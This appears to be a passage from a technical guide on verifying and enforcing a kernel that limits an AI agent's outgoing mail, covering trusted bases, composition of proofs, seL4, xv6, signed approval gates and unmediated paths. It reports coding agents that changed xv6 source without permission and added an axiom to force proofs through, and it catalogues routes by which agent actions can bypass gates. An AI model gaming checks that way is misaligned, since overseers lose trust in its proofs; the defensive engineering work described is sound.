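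The team should therefore list the functions in its kernel that have separate, handwritten compiled versions, and test both versions on extreme inputs. A talk by Lean's developers describes how SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to protect people's privacy in published statistics, avoids the compiler. It uses its own small program to extract the deployed code from Lean. Its users have to trust this extractor instead of the compiler, which helps only if the extractor is easier to examine.

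The same talk describes an approach to foreign code in Anneal, a tool that Google engineers are building for Rust. When the prover can't inspect an operation, programmers can state their assumptions about it as an explicit axiom. Reviewers can then find those assumptions, though they may still be wrong.

#### The lean-zip experiment

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports the best test so far of a verified Lean program and the software beneath it. It tested lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib that Pant described. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early.

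The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it, and the agent traced the crashes to two faults.

One fault was in the function that Lean's runtime uses to reserve memory for arrays of bytes. The function adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records. If a file's header gives a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then reads the file into that space and overwrites the memory beyond it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

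The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The parser took a file's size from the header without comparing it with the real file. A 156-byte archive could therefore make the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash. The ordinary *unzip* program checks the size first.

The tests found no memory errors in the verified compression and decompression code, which is a strong result for a format whose C implementations have a long history of such errors. It is weaker evidence that the code computes the right answer, because the tools mainly looked for crashes and memory errors. Lean's built-in protections, such as its checks on array access, probably explain much of the result. The main theorem alone can't explain it, because the theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker could supply a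 different file.

The runtime fault matters more than the parser crash for the mail team. If the process that holds q and the approvals also opened attachments, a crafted attachment might overwrite them. No theorem about the transition rule would prevent that, so the team should keep its kernel in a separate process that accepts only short, simple requests.

### A trusted-base inventory for the mail kernel

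The team can record what remains in a form like the one below, which assumes that the team compiles the kernel directly from Lean. The last column is for the answer, the date, and the name of the person who accepts any remaining risk.

| Part | What to record | Question | Answer, date and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Each theorem and the axioms it uses | Does any theorem use more than the standard three? | |
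| Build | Source snapshot, build machine and a fingerprint of the program | Did the deployed program come from the snapshot that Lean checked? | |
| Proof checkers | Name, version and origin of each | Has either had a soundness fix since the last check? | |
| Compiler | Lean version and any functions with handwritten compiled code | Do those functions match their definitions on extreme inputs? | |
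| Runtime and foreign code | Versions of Lean's runtime, GMP and other libraries | Can a stranger's file reach the kernel's process? | |
| Boundary adapter | Version and reviewer | Which tests compare the request it receives with the one the kernel checks? | |
| Operating system | Version and access settings | What else can change the kernel's memory or saved state? | |
| Hardware | Machine type and memory protection | Would the machine detect a flipped bit in q? | |

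## Combining verified components into a larger system

The inventory for the mail kernel lists many unproved parts. A team can shorten it by verifying more components, such as the code that resends a message after a network failure. But each new proof brings its own assumptions, and the proofs support a claim about the whole system only if the components satisfy one another's assumptions.

### Assumptions and guarantees

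The usual method for checking this is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has an assumption A about what it receives and a guarantee G about what it does, and its proof shows that G holds whenever A does. The mail kernel, for example, assumes that its inputs arrive one at a time and guarantees that S ≤ 3 and S(m) ≤ P(m). The approval screen could guarantee that it issues approve(m) only after a person has approved m. Together, these guarantees would ensure that the kernel sends only messages a person has approved.

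To combine n components, the team puts them in an order and writes E for everything it assumes about the outside world. The composition rule is:

```
if    E and G₁, ..., Gᵢ₋₁ imply Aᵢ, for every component i
and   E and G₁, ..., Gₙ imply the requirement
then  the requirement holds whenever E does
```

The argument takes the components in order. E implies A₁, so the first component provides G₁. E and G₁ imply A₂, so the second provides G₂, and so on until every guarantee holds.

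The rule also has four side conditions:

- Each proof must remain valid while the other components run. If the harness can write to the kernel's memory, S can exceed 3 even though the kernel's proof is correct.
- Neighbouring components must use terms in the same way. If the parser treats a message with two recipients as one message and the kernel treats it as two, the parser's guarantee may not support the kernel's assumption.
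- E and the guarantees must be able to hold together. Otherwise they imply any requirement, as the impossible premise did in an earlier section.
- No guarantee may depend on itself, either directly or through other components.

Two components can each satisfy their theorems while the combined system exceeds the intended limit. Suppose the kernel keeps its remaining message quota in a separate store. The kernel's theorem is that if every number it reads is at most 3, every number it saves is at most 3. The store's theorem is that if every number it receives is at most 3, every number it returns is at most 3. If the store starts with 100, it returns 100, the kernel allows a message and saves 99, and the store later returns 99. Both theorems are still true, because the kernel read a number above 3 and the store received one, but the agent can send 100 messages.

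The team can repair this argument by using the order of events. It proves that the store starts with a number no greater than 3, and that each component keeps its guarantee at every step as long as its assumption has held so far. A first number above 3 could then never appear, because the kernel saves such a number only after reading one, and the store returns one only after receiving one.

This repair works for safety properties, because any violation has a first moment, but not for liveness properties. Suppose the kernel eventually sends if the mail program eventually reports that it is ready, and the mail program eventually reports that it is ready if the kernel eventually sends. Each can wait forever for the other without violating either guarantee.

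### Three authorisations and nine deliveries

Because the mail server's confirmations sometimes get lost, the team adds a separately verified retry component. For each send(m) from the kernel, the component tries to submit m up to three times, stopping when the server confirms an attempt.

Let T be the number of attempts and D the number of deliveries to people outside the team. The kernel guarantees S ≤ 3, and the retry component guarantees T ≤ 3S. If the server delivers each attempt at most once, then

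D ≤ T ≤ 3S ≤ 9.

All nine deliveries can happen. The server delivers the first attempt at m₁, but the confirmation gets lost, so the retry component tries again. The same happens to the second attempt, and the third also arrives. If this happens with all three messages, the supplier receives nine deliveries.

Both components meet their guarantees, but the composition fails because S ≤ 3 and T ≤ 3S do not imply D ≤ 3. The approval rule also fails, because the reviewer approved one delivery of m₁ and the supplier received three.

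Nine deliveries would be rare, but four are enough to break the limit. Suppose the agent sends three messages in every task, the server delivers every attempt, and each confirmation has an independent 1% chance of being lost. The chance that at least one message's first attempt goes unconfirmed is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so the agent would exceed its limit in about 30 of every 1,000 tasks.

Suppressing duplicates at the mail server restores the bound. The kernel gives each authorisation its own identifier, the retry component puts that identifier on every attempt, and the server delivers at most one message for each identifier. Deliveries then can't outnumber authorisations, so D ≤ S ≤ 3.

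The server's behaviour is a new assumption that doesn't follow from either proof, and the company that runs the server may not guarantee it. A server that checks identifiers can still let duplicates through. Suppose it deletes each identifier an hour after the first delivery, and the retry component makes its attempts at 0, 30 and 90 minutes. The server suppresses the second attempt but delivers the third, so three authorisations can produce six deliveries. Six are also possible if the attempts go to two servers that don't share their lists of identifiers.

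The team could instead put the retry component in front of the kernel, so that the kernel counts every attempt as a new request. D ≤ 3 would then require only that the server deliver each attempt at most once. But each retry would use up an approval and part of the quota, so three failed attempts at the first message would leave nothing for the other two. The team has to choose between relying on the server's memory and losing messages when the network fails.

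The same kind of defect can appear in systems with several agents. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli describe an example in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026). In their workflow for moderating social network accounts, an account can lose trust points several times for one bad post if each agent that notices the post lowers the score separately. Their software checks a workflow's design against twelve rules about how its parts connect. They tested it on 48 workflows with known flaws and 168 variants with altered structures, and report that it detected violations reliably, even when a variant split one task between several agents. Such a check takes little effort and can catch a missing step that combines the evidence, but it examines a description of the workflow and proves nothing about the code.

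### Layered refinement and confidentiality

Components can also form layers, with each layer implementing the description that the layer above relies on. If the machine code refines the source code, and the source code refines an abstract specification, then the machine code refines the abstract specification. This conclusion follows only if both proofs use the same description of the source code. The descriptions differ, for example, if one treats an overflow as an error and the other lets the number wrap round to zero.

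Layers let each proof leave out most of the detail below it. In the xv6 proof, the lowest layer describes how a processor translates an address and fetches an instruction. The next layer gives each instruction a specification, and the proofs about kernel functions use those specifications. Proofs about ordinary programs, such as the one that prints text, use the specifications of the system calls, so they don't need to include the processor's address tables.

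Refinement preserves any property that we can check on one behaviour at a time, such as the limit S ≤ 3. To check confidentiality, we have to compare behaviours, because what an outsider observes must not depend on the secret.

Suppose the specification lets the kernel send two approved messages in either order. A programmer writes the kernel to send them alphabetically if the company has signed a confidential contract, and in reverse order if it hasn't. The specification allows both orders, so the program is a correct refinement. But an outsider who knows the rule can tell from the order whether the company has signed the contract.

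Combining two components can also break confidentiality. Suppose one component hides a secret bit b by publishing b when a random bit r is 0 and the opposite of b when r is 1. To anyone who doesn't know r, the output looks like a coin toss. A second component publishes r in an audit log, which by itself reveals nothing about b. Anyone who reads both outputs can work out b. The first component's proof assumed that r would stay secret, and the second component broke that assumption without violating its own specification.

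A team that needs confidentiality therefore has to prove it for the combined system, at the level of detail an outsider can observe. *seL4* notes that its own proof of correctness doesn't cover covert channels, the indirect routes by which one program can pass information to another, and that the abstract model may not be precise enough to describe them.

### seL4 and the HACMS vehicles

The seL4 operating-system kernel is the best-known verified component for building larger systems. Its central result is a refinement theorem, and researchers later added security proofs.

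| Property | Meaning | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The abstract specification allows every behaviour of the C code | The original proof assumes a correct compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code, and covers one processor |
| Authority confinement | No component ever gains more access than the policy gives it | The policy must meet the theorem's conditions |
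| Integrity | A component can change only the data that the policy lets it change | The same |
| Confidentiality | A component learns about another only where the policy allows it | The configuration must meet stricter conditions, and the proof excludes timing |
| Correctness of the compiled kernel | The earlier results also hold for the machine code | ARMv7 processors |

The result in the last row removes the need to trust the compiler, but only for that type of processor. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists seven processor architectures that seL4 could run on, including Intel's. At the time, the full set of proofs was current for ARMv7, and the functional correctness proof also covered ARMv7a with virtual machine support. A team running seL4 on an Intel server then would not have had an up-to-date proof for its kernel. Proof coverage changes between versions, so a team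 should check its exact version, processor and settings against the project's current list.

The same article describes what engineers built on seL4 in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. One of the programme's vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. In 2013, professional attackers broke into the original version and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they chose. In February 2017, a rebuilt version flew a mission with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

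The engineers relied on the vehicle's architecture instead of verifying all of its software. The article explains this architecture using a smaller research quadcopter with a similar design. The quadcopter's mission computer runs the camera software and the wireless link inside a Linux virtual machine, where both may be faulty or malicious. A separate component holds the encryption keys and checks commands from the ground. Only this component is connected to the driver that passes messages to the flight computer.

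In assume-guarantee terms, seL4 guarantees that the components are isolated except for the connections in the design, and the encryption component guarantees that it passes on only authenticated commands. Together, these guarantees keep the camera software from steering the aircraft, whatever code it runs. This conclusion depends on attackers being unable to break the encryption, and it does not cover radio jamming.

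The argument also requires the running system to match the design. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and one error could connect two components that should be separate. The project therefore used the CAmkES tool to generate the configuration and the communication code from a description of the architecture. CAmkES also generates proofs that both match the description. The researchers separately proved that the program that sets up seL4 after start-up creates the intended configuration.

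Even so, the tools did not prove the whole system secure. The flight was one demonstration, and, as Anderson warned about tiger teams, a failed attack proves little by itself. The two tests were years apart, so they were not a controlled comparison. The architecture makes the result more convincing because it explains why an attack through the camera should fail. HACMS is therefore good evidence that a team can protect a critical function by isolating it properly, without verifying everything else. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, so the method doesn't require a whole team of proof experts.

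The approach works only for properties that isolation and a few trusted components can enforce, so it doesn't cover requirements such as sending the supplier the right list of bugs.

### The xv6 verification

To make seL4 easier to verify, its developers kept most concurrency out of the kernel. They verified a version for one processor and turned off interrupts while the kernel ran, except at a few chosen points. The developers of xv6 did not limit concurrency to make verification easier. Their kernel runs on several processors, can switch tasks in the middle of a system call, and works with devices that write to memory on their own.

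In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, two researchers report verifying all 6,657 lines of xv6's C and assembly code with coding agents. The work took 102 days, including building the verification framework. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. They also found a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean.

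The proof is about the compiled kernel's 8,725 instructions, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. But a small change to the source can move instructions throughout the program and break many proofs. The researchers say their agents can repair these proofs without much help.

#### How the top-level theorem exposes mismatches

Each function in xv6 has a specification of what its caller must provide and what the caller gets back. The proofs treat access to memory as something one part of the program can own. For example, to change a shared counter, a function must acquire a lock, which gives it ownership of the counter's memory, and it must return ownership when it releases the lock. Because every other function follows the same rule, a proof about the function can treat the counter as if no other processor existed while the function holds the lock.

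A function can satisfy a specification whose requirements no caller can meet. For example, the specification might accidentally require ownership of the same memory location twice, which is impossible because a location has only one owner. The function's proof would still succeed, but it would be worthless. Similarly, a proof may assume a kernel invariant that can never hold.

The top-level theorem exposes these defects because it covers the complete system, starting from the actual bytes of the kernel and the initial disk. To prove it, the agents had to show that every invariant holds at the start and that each caller provides what the function it calls requires. If two specifications don't fit together, the proof fails at the point where they connect.

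The function *iget* takes a file's number and returns the kernel's record for that file. A simple specification would require only that the function return a record in use. But another process could delete the file and give its number to a new file, and the caller would then receive the wrong record. The researchers therefore required each caller to prove that nobody could free the record in the meantime.

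One caller, which follows paths such as "/a/..", could not meet this requirement because the kernel had a bug. The kernel could follow ".." from a directory that another process had already deleted, and could also create new files in a deleted directory. The bug could crash the kernel. A proof of *iget* alone, using the simpler specification, would have missed it.

The agents sometimes tried to work around a mismatch instead of reporting it. While working on the function that creates file records, an agent changed the xv6 source code to make a proof succeed, and on another attempt it added an axiom. The researchers caught the source change because the agent had no permission to update the official code, and the added axiom showed up in an automatic list of the theorem's axioms. The original claim could not be proved because a neighbouring function contained a bug.

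#### Counting across components

The researchers also faced a counting problem much like the mail agent's. xv6 first writes disk changes to a fixed-size log, and each group of changes may use only a limited number of blocks. The researchers first counted every write, but this count could exceed the limit even though the kernel was correct, because the log stores repeated writes to the same block only once. They had to count distinct blocks instead.

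That still wasn't enough for path lookups. If another process deletes each directory while a lookup is passing through it, the lookup may have to record every deletion in the log. The number of blocks stays within the limit only because the deleting process has already logged the same ones. The agents completed the proof after the researchers asked them to account for blocks that different operations share.

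The log therefore suppresses duplicates, as the mail server did in the earlier example. The agents could prove that the log does this because it belongs to the verified kernel, while the mail team can only assume that someone else's server does the same.

#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes what may appear on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print "hello world" or one of several error messages, but nothing else. For a set of supported shell commands, the theorem covers the kernel, the shell and the programs that run the commands. If the user overwrites the shell program, the theorem no longer restricts the output, although the kernel's rules still hold.

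The researchers have not proved liveness, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem. They ran xv6 separately to confirm that it produces output. They have not proved confidentiality between processes either, so one program might still learn another's data. The result also depends on the proof checker and the models of the processor, memory and devices.

Proving a top-level theorem also checks component specifications only as far as the proof depends on them. For example, the specification of xv6's function for printing debug messages doesn't state exactly which characters appear, because the researchers didn't need that information. Another team reusing the function would have to check whether the specification was strong enough for its own purpose.

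### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The xv6 researchers had a formal model of every device in their system, but an agent deals with hotels, banks and mail servers that it can't inspect. A proof about its actions therefore has to include assumptions about other companies. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to combine verified tools while recording those assumptions.

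In this design, people first agree on a formal contract. In the example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract lets the agent commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. For every tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call respects these limits. A program called the Airlock determines what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

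The mail kernel decides using a fixed rule, whereas the Airlock leaves the reasoning to the agent. Each tool comes with a model of the states that a call could produce, including those that occur while the call is running. The agent must prove that all of these states satisfy the contract, allowing for everything it can't see. It must also prove that the model includes at least one possible state, because otherwise the first proof could be vacuous in a situation that the model doesn't cover.

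#### Combining modules

Ciliberto and colleagues package tools into modules. A payment module, for example, contains a tool for making payments, a record of payment instructions, and a formal description of how that record relates to the real bank account. The module also describes what may change while it is idle, such as a merchant collecting an earlier payment.

Each module needs two local guarantees. *Coverage* means that the tool's model includes every state that using the tool can produce. *Fidelity* means that the module's records remain true of the world. The payment module achieves fidelity for its instructions by recording each one before sending it and never deleting the record, even if the request times out.

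That last rule prevents a financial version of the nine deliveries. Suppose the agent has committed 1,100 euros and tries to book a hotel for 900, but the request times out. The 900 stays in the record, so the total is 2,000 and the agent can't prove that another booking would be within the budget. If the module had deleted the timed-out instruction, the agent could have tried again, and the bank might have paid both, bringing the total to 2,900 euros. The rule can also prevent a useful second attempt when the first payment never reached the bank.

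The researchers prove that if every module has coverage and fidelity and the modules are compatible, the combined system also has coverage and fidelity. Modules are compatible if running one module's tool changes another module only in ways the second already allows for. For example, the payment module allows for a merchant charging the account during a hotel booking, so this charge doesn't break compatibility. If the booking tool could also delete payment instructions, the modules would be incompatible, and the team would have to revise the modules' descriptions or analyse the modules together.

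This is an assume-guarantee rule, and it lets a team reuse a module's proofs in different contracts, though each contract still needs some work of its own. Suppose a travel contract uses two payment companies, each with its own limit of 1,200 euros. Both modules can be correct while the total reaches 2,400 euros, so the contract must also require the combined total to stay within 2,000 euros.

New records also need new checks. A team might add a register of completed purchases that links each booking to its payment. After a cancellation, an entry is still true if it means that the hotel issued a confirmation, but false if it means that the hotel still holds the room, even though nobody has changed the register.

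#### What people still have to answer for

The overall guarantee depends on seven assumptions. The examples below show how each could fail.

| What must be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A soundness defect lets a false claim through |
| The models include every state that a tool can produce | A payment tool adds a fee that its model leaves out |
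| The contract starts in an acceptable state, and the Airlock keeps it there between calls | The Airlock doesn't stop the contract before its deadline |
| The Airlock follows its specified procedure | It checks a proof about one payment and makes another |
| The records describe the world correctly | A hotel cancels a booking that the record lists as held |
| Satisfying the contract is enough to provide the specified protection | The contract limits payments but not later charges |
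| The agent has no other way to act | The agent gets hold of the payment password |

Module proofs help with the second and fifth assumptions, but they depend on further conditions. For the payment module, the bank must reject instructions without the proper credentials. To limit the actual charges, it must also respect the maximum in each instruction. Proofs about the Airlock cannot guarantee that the bank does either.

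Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether the parties prove each condition, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. Making a party responsible for a condition doesn't make it true. A bank may agree to compensate the family for an excess charge, but the family still needs evidence that the bank enforces the limit.

They single out specifications and interactions with outside components as known sources of failure even in verified systems, and cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues. The nine deliveries come from such an interaction. The mail team could use the same record for its retry component:

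| Condition | How the team deals with it |
|---|---|
| The kernel authorises at most three messages | Proof |
| Every attempt carries the identifier of its authorisation | Proof about the retry component |
| The server delivers at most one message for each identifier | The mail company takes responsibility, and the team tests it with lost confirmations |
| The server remembers identifiers for longer than the retry period | The mail company states the period, and the team sets a shorter limit on retries |
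| A server failure erases the list of identifiers | The project leader accepts the risk or turns off retries after a failure |

The evidence for Proof-Carrying Contracts is mostly mathematical. The researchers have published Lean proofs and an implementation, but the paper doesn't measure how often agents can find the required proofs in time or how many useful tasks they complete. These measurements matter because an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even when the action would be safe.

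The contract can also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent could prove that every booking satisfies the contract and still book a trip the family can't take.

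## Installing the kernel so that every effect passes through it

The mail kernel's theorem limits the messages that the kernel sends, but the supplier may also receive messages that never passed through it. Let U be the number of external messages that leave by another route during a task. If the mail server delivers each authorised message at most once, the total number of deliveries D satisfies

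D ≤ S + U ≤ 3 + U.

The proof establishes that S ≤ 3 but gives no information about U, because a message that never reaches the kernel doesn't appear in any trace. To conclude that D ≤ 3, the team must also ensure that U = 0. Moon and Varshney assume this condition and call it effect exclusivity. In a real deployment, whether it holds depends on passwords, network rules and process permissions, none of which appear in the theorem.

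*CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes signed permits for agents' actions, includes a test that adds a direct route to a protected effect and turns mediation off. The effect then happens even though every permit check on the normal route still works correctly, so proving more about that route would not prevent it. *PerMIT* (2026) presents Lean proofs about protecting an agent's long-term memory, but warns that Lean's acceptance of them does not certify that the formal model matches a deployed harness.

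Such deployment assumptions do fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

### An installation procedure

The team should start with what the agent's process is able to do, since the list of tools covers only what the developers intended.

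1. List every way the agent or its harness could cause an effect in scope, and the credential that each one needs. Include background jobs, retries, recovery after a crash, and tools that start other programs.
2. Assign each effect to a path through the kernel, or decide that the agent doesn't need it.
3. Remove all other authority from the agent, so that its process can only submit requests.
4. Bind the approved request to the exact bytes that will leave.
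5. Make every failure end in a refusal.
6. Test that permitted messages arrive and forbidden ones don't, using the agent's real account and network settings.

For the mail agent, the first three steps might produce this table.

| Effect | What makes it possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A message to an outside address | The team's mail password | Give the password only to a dispatcher, a small program that sends what the kernel allows |
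| A message inside the team | The same password | Use the dispatcher for these too, and have it decide which addresses are outside |
| A notification to the supplier when the agent changes a shared file | A file account that can write | Replace it with a read-only account |
| A message through another online service | Open access to the internet | Let the agent's process connect only to a short list of services |
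| An urgent message from an administrator | The administrator's own account | Keep it out of the agent's reach and log its use |

The shared file is easy to miss because people rarely think of saving a file as sending a message. The second row matters because a harness that sent internal mail directly would need a password that also works for external mail.

The fourth step stops the agent from getting approval for one message and sending another. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that does this for uploads to cloud storage. An approval service signs a pass for one action. The pass includes the destination, the file's length and its hash (a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any byte changes). Just before the upload, the adapter computes the length and hash again from the data it is about to send. The gate compares them with the pass and marks the pass as used. In 4,800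 test uploads, the stored bytes matched the approved ones. The method requires that no other component change the data between the gate's check and the upload.

For the mail agent, the dispatcher should build the complete message, including attachments, before the reviewer reads it, and then send that stored version. If other software adds a paragraph or expands a recipient list after approval, the reviewer has approved a different message from the one sent. Shivakumar and colleagues bind requests to their contents without a hash. Their agent refers to stored results by handles, and the adapter looks up the values, so the agent can't name a public summary and submit a private report.

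Getting approval early speeds up the final check but not the whole process. When a pass was ready in advance, Wang's final check took less than 12 milliseconds in 95% of attempts at every load tested. When the worker had to request approval first, the 95th-percentile time ranged from 25 to 334 milliseconds. But prepared uploads waited in a batch, so with one worker the average time from preparation to verified upload rose from 0.05 to 4.3 seconds. This delay would matter little for the mail agent, which already has to wait for a person to read each message.

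The fifth step depends heavily on the third. If the kernel doesn't respond, the harness must not send the message itself. Wang warns that ordinary retry code can hide fallbacks that let requests through when the gate is down. Once only the dispatcher has the password, a fallback in the harness can't send mail. But a kernel crash then stops all of the agent's mail until someone restarts the kernel.

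The tests have to cover both delivery and refusal, because a disconnected mail server would pass every test of refusals. The team can first send three approved messages and compare their text and attachments with what the reviewer saw. It can then request a fourth message and, in a new task, an unapproved one. In both cases it should check the recipient's inbox, since an error message from the harness doesn't prove that nothing was sent. Wang also recommends trying to reach the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, and stopping the gate to see whether any other worker can still act. The team should also restart the system mid-task and check that the quota survives. If a simulated mail server replaces the real one, it should refuse whatever the real one refuses, as *Bounded Loops* recommends for all such stand-ins.

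### Observing decisions and enforcing them

Before letting the kernel block anything, a team may want to run it beside the existing harness, in what Wang calls a shadow deployment. The software records each request and what the gate would have decided, but every request goes ahead. The records can reveal missing adapters, faulty translations and rules that would block useful work, but they can't show that the gate prevents anything. In an enforced deployment, no effect in scope can happen without the gate's permission. Wang argues that moving from shadow to enforced deployment takes more than changing a setting, because the team has to test the real arrangement of credentials and workers. Claims about enforcement must exclude any route that the gate only observes.

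Shadow records also miss any message sent by another route, because the kernel can log only the requests it receives. The team should therefore compare the kernel's log with the mail server's and investigate every delivery that has no matching decision. This comparison may take a long time to reveal a rare route. If a background job sends mail directly in one task out of 1,000, and tasks are independent, comparing the logs for 300 tasks has about a 26% chance of revealing it. Searching the code and the list of credentials is likely to find such a job sooner.

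ZeroGate does not enforce its decisions against every program. The service that performs the upload checks a receipt that the caller supplies, but can't confirm that the gate recorded the decision. Wang therefore treats the program that runs the requests as trusted, and limits the claim accordingly. Using ZeroGate in practice with untrusted programs would require either a trusted dispatcher that alone holds the credential, as in the mail team's design, or a destination that can verify the gate's decision.

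### Faults in the boundary adapter

Even if every request reaches the kernel, the adapter can describe a request incorrectly. Parsing is the most obvious source of such errors, because an address field may contain a display name, several addresses or the name of a mailing list. The safest way to avoid missing a second recipient, as in the earlier example, is to parse the field once. The adapter turns the request into a record with one address, and the dispatcher builds the outgoing message from that record alone.

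Type conversion can make values equal that the kernel treats as different. Lean's natural numbers have no maximum, but many programs store numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³. The identifiers 9,007,199,254,740,992 and 9,007,199,254,740,993 become equal when stored this way, so an approval for one message could match another. Sending identifiers as text avoids this.

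The opposite fault is for one thing to have two representations. *CONTINUITY* sorts the fields of its signed records and allows only whole numbers in them, so that equal records produce equal bytes. But it doesn't claim to implement the full standard for this, and it notes that production systems also need a rule for Unicode text. Without such a rule, an address containing "é" could have two encodings that the kernel treats as different, even though they look identical to the reviewer.

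The adapter also gives the kernel the identity of whoever is acting. Wang's passes name a holder and a session, but the gate only compares these names with those the adapter supplies and does not authenticate whoever presents the pass. In the mail system, the adapter should take the reviewer's identity from an authenticated login, never from a field in the request.

The theorem holds for each task separately, so the limit on messages also depends on which task a request is assigned to. If the harness restarts and the adapter reports a new task, the kernel starts again with q = 3, and the supplier can receive six messages across the two tasks. The team therefore has to decide who may open a task, and the agent should not be able to.

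Wang's gate waits for exclusive access to its database before checking whether a pass has expired, so it catches passes that expire during the wait. A pass can still expire between that check and the upload. Restoring the database from an old backup would make used passes valid again, and for the mail kernel, it would give the agent back quota it had already used.

#### Relying on the object being checked

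*Bounded Loops* describes a harness that requires a reason for every passing verdict. The harness originally checked for empty reasons with the reason object's own test for emptiness, so an empty object could pass as non-empty. A second check used the same test and accepted such objects too. The repaired harness applies its own test to the reason's text.

The defect does little harm in a record of reasons, but the mail adapter would have the same defect if it read the number of recipients from a field the agent had filled in. The adapter should count the addresses itself. ZeroGate's upload service has a similar weakness, because it relies on the caller for evidence of the gate's decision.

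#### Changes between check and use

The reviewer might approve a message with a file attached, and a colleague might then edit the file before the message is sent. Storing the attachment's bytes at approval solves this problem, but it doesn't help when the approval depends on something outside the message, such as who belongs to a mailing list.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this kind of fault in agents that check something with one tool and act on it with another. One remedy uses a language model to label risky pairs of tools and merges each risky pair into a single tool, which removes the delay between the two calls. Other remedies rewrite the user's prompt and monitor the sequence of calls. Together, they reduced the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8% in a benchmark of 66 tasks, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Two-thirds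 of the flaws remained, so these measures do not replace a check at the moment of sending.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) ties each decision to the records it was based on. Its adapter takes a snapshot of the authoritative records before the decision and gives the snapshot a revision number. A user's confirmation works once, for one exact proposal and one revision, so it no longer applies after a relevant record changes. This strongly protects records that the team controls. But if another company runs the mailing list, the list's members can change after the snapshot without changing the revision number. The mail team should therefore replace a list with individual addresses before asking for approval.

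#### Pauses and retries

*LEANGUARD* also reserves a single-use operation before the tool runs and blocks a second attempt while the outcome is unknown. This rule would have prevented the nine deliveries in the previous section if it had been applied to every delivery attempt, but it would also have left some messages undelivered.

Agent frameworks often have their own functions for pausing, cancelling and resuming, and a team might rely on these for approvals. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks with small programs that involved no language model. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back one action while another from the same step went ahead. One framework design also repeated an effect when the run resumed, because it reran the interrupted step from the beginning.

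In trials that connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. A team could therefore use such a framework for months without noticing the fault. The mail kernel avoids the problem because it doesn't treat the framework's pause as an approval. A second message in the same step needs its own approval record, whatever the framework does with the first.

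### Governed MCP's withdrawn claim

Listing every path is harder than it sounds, as the history of *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows. *Governed MCP* built a gateway for agents' tool calls into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. The calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. Agents run in a sandbox that can't address the gateway's memory. The gateway, which has no machine-checked proof, applies fixed rules and uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous.

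In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths. In the July 2026 revision, Son withdrew that claim, rebuilt the test and counted 59 paths, of which the gateway mediates 43. System calls, in the third row below, are requests that programs make to the operating system.

| Surface | Paths | Mediated | No decision needed, according to Son | Not yet mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
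| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Son now claims complete mediation only for the surfaces in the first two rows. The ten paths that need no decision either return descriptive information or reach no resource that the policy governs. The other six reach governed resources without passing through the gateway, and Son plans to close them in a later version. The gateway therefore covers 43 of the 49 paths that need a decision, or 88%. High coverage does not guarantee that a message limit holds, though, because a single open path that can send mail is enough to make U greater than zero.

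The evidence for the narrower claim also has limits. For each of the 20 tools, the test requested a decision from the gateway without running the tool, which confirms that the gateway can judge a call to that tool. The claim that no call can avoid the gateway rests on the structure of the code, an argument Son describes as structural, not formal. The argument assumes that the operating system has no exploitable faults and that the sandbox's compiler is correct. It does not cover changes between check and use when several operations run at once.

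Mediation does not make the gateway's decisions correct either. On 101 calls that Son wrote and labelled, the gateway blocked 30 of 37 dangerous calls and 9 of 64 harmless ones. It refuses every call when its language model is unavailable, but this doesn't prevent errors when the model is available and wrong. A verified kernel, by contrast, follows its rule exactly, but something else has to ensure that every effect passes through it.

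### Enforcement in the harness, the operating system and the network

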